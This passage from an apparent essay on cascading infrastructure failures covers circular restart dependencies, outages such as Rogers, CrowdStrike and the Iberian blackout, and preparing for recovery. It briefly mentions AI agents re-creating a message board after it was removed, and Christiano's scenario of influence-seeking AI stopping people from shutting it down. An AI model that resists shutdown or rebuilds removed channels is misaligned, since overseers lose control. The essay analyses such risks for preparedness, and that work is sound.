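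In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), Korkali and colleagues made a more basic correction to the original model, which included only the harm that a connection can do. They replaced its abstract links with a more realistic model of how electricity flows and how operators use communications to control it. In all but the most extreme case, connecting the two networks more closely made the grid less vulnerable, because better communications helped to contain a cascade.

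The example that inspired the model is also doubtful. Buldyrev and colleagues used data from Italy, where they thought failures had spread between the power grid and its communications network during the blackout of September 2003. Official investigators attributed the blackout mainly to the loss of power lines from Switzerland.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) analyse how AI might lead to human extinction or another permanent loss. They cite the model as evidence that dependence can make cascades worse, but say that applying it to real infrastructure requires evidence about actual dependencies and protections, and that the model does not by itself establish a path to extinction or permanent collapse. The model also doesn't include repairs, so it can show how much of a system fails but not how long the failure lasts.

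### What each system needs in order to restart

Whether a joint failure lasts depends on what each failed system needs in order to restart. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) note in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that power cuts can cause internet outages, which can then cause more power cuts. They also imagine AI systems controlling the water supply that cools the data centres that run AI systems. If the cooling failed, the software that should fix it might stop too.

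The table shows similar circles among three present-day services, along with ways out of them.

| Service | What it needs to restart | How it could start without the others |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Voice and data links between control rooms and power plants | Hydroelectric plants with their own batteries, radios |
| Telephones and internet | Electricity, software that manages the network | Batteries, generators, engineers at the equipment |
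| Cloud computing | Electricity, network connections, working logins | Generators, emergency passwords and tools stored on site |

A circular dependency like this prevents a restart only if no system in it can start alone. One hydroelectric plant and a few radios may be enough to begin, though restarting from so little will be slow.

In July 2022, the Canadian telephone company Rogers made a change to its routers that brought down its mobile and fixed networks for about 26 hours and affected more than 12 million customers. Its staff relied on those same networks to talk to one another. According to the consultancy Xona Partners, which reviewed the outage for Canada's telecommunications regulator, Rogers had to send its engineers SIM cards from rival companies. This simple fix worked because another company's network was still running.

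Timing matters as well, because backup supplies run out. Suppose a grid takes 16 hours to restart when its telephones work and twice as long without them. If the telephones have batteries for B hours, and B is at most 16, the restart takes

B + 2(16 − B) = 32 − B hours

Restarting the service takes 24 hours with 8 hours of battery power, and 28 hours with only 4. By then, generators at hospitals and water works that had a day's fuel have stopped. A delay in restarting one service can therefore bring down others that survived the original failure.

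Work at half speed still finishes eventually. The restart in this example becomes impossible only if work stops without telephones and nobody can find another way to communicate. Most mutual dependence between real systems probably delays recovery rather than preventing it, as the loss of telephone lines did in Spain in 2025.

### Why every failure so far has ended

All nine failures in the earlier comparison ended, most of them within a day. CrowdStrike's customers took the longest to recover, and almost all their computers were working again after ten days. Companies then fixed the specific faults, and often the procedures that had allowed them.

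The number of recoveries is weaker evidence than it looks. If each major failure had the same independent chance of being permanent, nine recoveries would rule out only chances above about 28 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A thousand recoveries would lower that limit to 0.3 per cent, but only for future failures that resemble past ones. The reasons the failures ended give a sceptic a better argument, because several of them would also apply to a much larger failure.

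Software failures usually leave the equipment intact. AT&T's switches worked again with the previous program, and Cloudflare's servers with an older file. A society that lost most of its software for a week would still have its power plants, computers, roads and stored copies of the programs.

Cascades also tend to stop when the conditions that sustain them disappear. AT&T's resets depended on heavy traffic, which fell late in the evening. After Spain's grid collapsed, the high voltage that had been disconnecting equipment was gone. Engineers who restart a system after a total collapse at least do not have to stop the original cascade too.

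Failures have also been limited in extent so far. France and Morocco kept their electricity, AT&T's rivals kept connecting calls, and more than 99 per cent of the world's Windows computers did not receive or run CrowdStrike's faulty file. In each case, help could come from outside. People also improvised. Some airports in India, for example, issued handwritten boarding passes during the CrowdStrike outage.

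Societies have recovered from physical destruction, which is harder to repair than faulty software. After Hurricane Maria wrecked Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, some customers waited about eleven months for power. Workers and equipment from the mainland helped restore it.

Sienicki and Sienicki add that people are spread across the world and live in very different circumstances, so a catastrophe that ruins one region may leave another able to cope. They also warn against treating a slow recovery as a permanent loss. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain what rules out every realistic path to recovery. Christiano's influence-seeking systems would be such an explanation if they existed and were powerful enough, but dependence on automation alone is not, at least in today's world.

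### What would make recovery much harder

The sceptical argument relies on skilled people, working tools and outside help, and automation could reduce all of these.

Recovery can depend, for example, on how many people are available to make repairs by hand. CrowdStrike's file stopped about 8.5 million computers. The table shows how long it would take to repair them all manually if each technician worked eight hours a day.

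| Technicians | 15 minutes per computer | 1 hour per computer |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 days | 11 days |
| 10,000 | 27 days | 106 days |
| 1,000 | 266 days | Almost 3 years |

The longer repair time could represent technicians who are out of practice, a danger that Bainbridge described, or who have lost the AI tools they normally use to diagnose faults. The last row is too pessimistic, because people would train more technicians and repair the most important computers first. But it shows how a fault that now causes a week of serious disruption could cause a year of it without becoming more complicated.

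Automation that nobody can replace is also harder to switch off. In Amazon's outage, engineers made progress largely by restricting automated systems. They could do this because the underlying services could run without those systems for a while. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may have the legal authority and the physical means to stop a system but no workable alternative to it. Stopping a dangerous system would then cause much of the damage that stopping it was meant to prevent.

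No single company has to decide that society should lose its manual skills. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a "catastrophic threshold failure", in which each of several agents adjusts something useful without seeing what the others do. In his model, the result improves with the total of their adjustments, up to a threshold T:

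- Up to T, the result is a + total.
- Above T, the result is a − total.

Here a is a constant. If T is 100 and ten agents each contribute 10, the result is a + 100. If one of them contributes 11 instead, the result is a − 101. Manheim's example is fishing fleets that each watch only their own waters until the whole fish population collapses.

His model concerns agents that pursue imperfect measures of their goals, but the same thing could happen with repair staff. Each company might cut its technicians on the assumption that it could hire contractors in an emergency. That works until a failure strikes all the companies at once and they all call the same contractors. The threshold would probably be less sharp than in Manheim's model, since each missing technician adds some delay. Manheim called the failures of this kind he had seen "minimally disruptive", though he expected them to get worse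 as AI systems became more sophisticated and more numerous.

Shared AI models could also weaken repair. Kolt and colleagues warn that defects in a widely used model can spread to all its applications, so that safety failures in different places are no longer independent. If a grid operator, a telephone company and a cloud provider all diagnosed faults with the same model, one defect could leave all three without that help on the same day. Keeping a different model in reserve would only partly solve this, because different models often make the same mistakes. A written procedure and someone who has practised it would be a more independent backup.

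Kolt and colleagues also argue that people may be too slow to oversee AI systems at scale, so automated oversight may become necessary despite its own risks. That may be right for everyday operation, but automated oversight is another system that must work during a recovery. If it runs on the same model or in the same data centre as the systems it oversees, it could fail with them.

Sienicki and Sienicki note that a recovery arrangement may also depend on the infrastructure it is supposed to replace. Rogers's engineers found that their telephones depended on the network that had failed. An organisation can look for such dependencies by switching off a copy of its whole system and trying to restart it with only the tools it would have after a real collapse. A test that restarts one part while everything else keeps running would miss them.

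A worldwide failure would also remove most outside help. Spain could draw on electricity from France and Morocco because the blackout, which also took down Portugal, did not spread to them. A faulty program, however, can reach every country within minutes. If it also damaged equipment that takes a year to build, such as large transformers, every country would need replacements from the same few factories, which might lack power too. Among failures that don't involve an influence-seeking AI, this is probably the most plausible route to a loss lasting years. But it requires several unlikely conditions at once, and even then some regions would probably recover and help the others.

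Repair would become a different kind of problem if automated systems worked against it. The agents at OpenAI set up a new message board after losing their old one, which shows that an unwanted behaviour can return after someone accidentally or deliberately removes its traces. But those agents depended on computers that OpenAI controlled, and Hugging Face could shut them out. None of the failures examined here came close to the permanent loss Christiano describes, which would require AI systems to have enough computers, electricity and physical force to stop people from controlling those computers or shutting the systems out.

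### When to prepare

Christiano worried that if people dealt well with small failures, there might be no medium-sized ones to prompt a stronger response before a very large one. So far there have been plenty of medium-sized failures, including the CrowdStrike outage, the Iberian blackout and the attack on Hugging Face. The greater danger may be that people fix the particular fault each time without reducing their general dependence on automated systems.

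Kolt and colleagues argue for acting early, even with limited information. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders may work well at the start but achieve little once the disease is everywhere. By the time the evidence is good, the measure may have stopped working. The same reasoning applies well to manual skill. A company that still employs people who can restart its systems by hand can pay them to train others, but once those people have retired, it may have to work out the procedures again from old documents.

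Early action also has drawbacks, and the safe limit is hard to know in advance. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, observes that technologies that spread rapidly across sectors or operate under competitive pressure can upset previously stable forms of regulation. Regulators then have to balance caution against performance while still learning what is safe. A company that keeps spare staff for a rare disaster may lose business to one that does not, so companies will probably prepare too little unless regulators require all of them to prepare.

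Preventing failures and preparing to recover from them both reduce the risk, but they can be hard to compare. Sienicki and Sienicki give a formula that separates them. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe caused partly by AI, and Q the probability that humanity avoids a permanent loss if the catastrophe happens. Then

probability of permanent loss = p(1 − Q) + probability of permanent loss without a catastrophe

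The last term covers cases such as a gradual loss of human control. Sienicki and Sienicki give no values for these quantities, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate them.

The formula shows that Q alone can be misleading. Suppose p is 10 per cent and Q is 99 per cent, so the risk of permanent loss through catastrophe is 0.1 per cent. A new safeguard prevents nine-tenths of the recoverable catastrophes and half of the unrecoverable ones. A larger share of the remaining catastrophes are unrecoverable, so Q falls to about 95 per cent, even though the risk of permanent loss has halved to 0.05 per cent.

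Christiano thought that reducing society's dependence on machines might be very expensive, and for everyday work it surely would be. Preparing for a restart should cost much less. A telephone company needs only enough people, radios and stored software to get its automatic switches running again, not enough operators to connect every call by hand.
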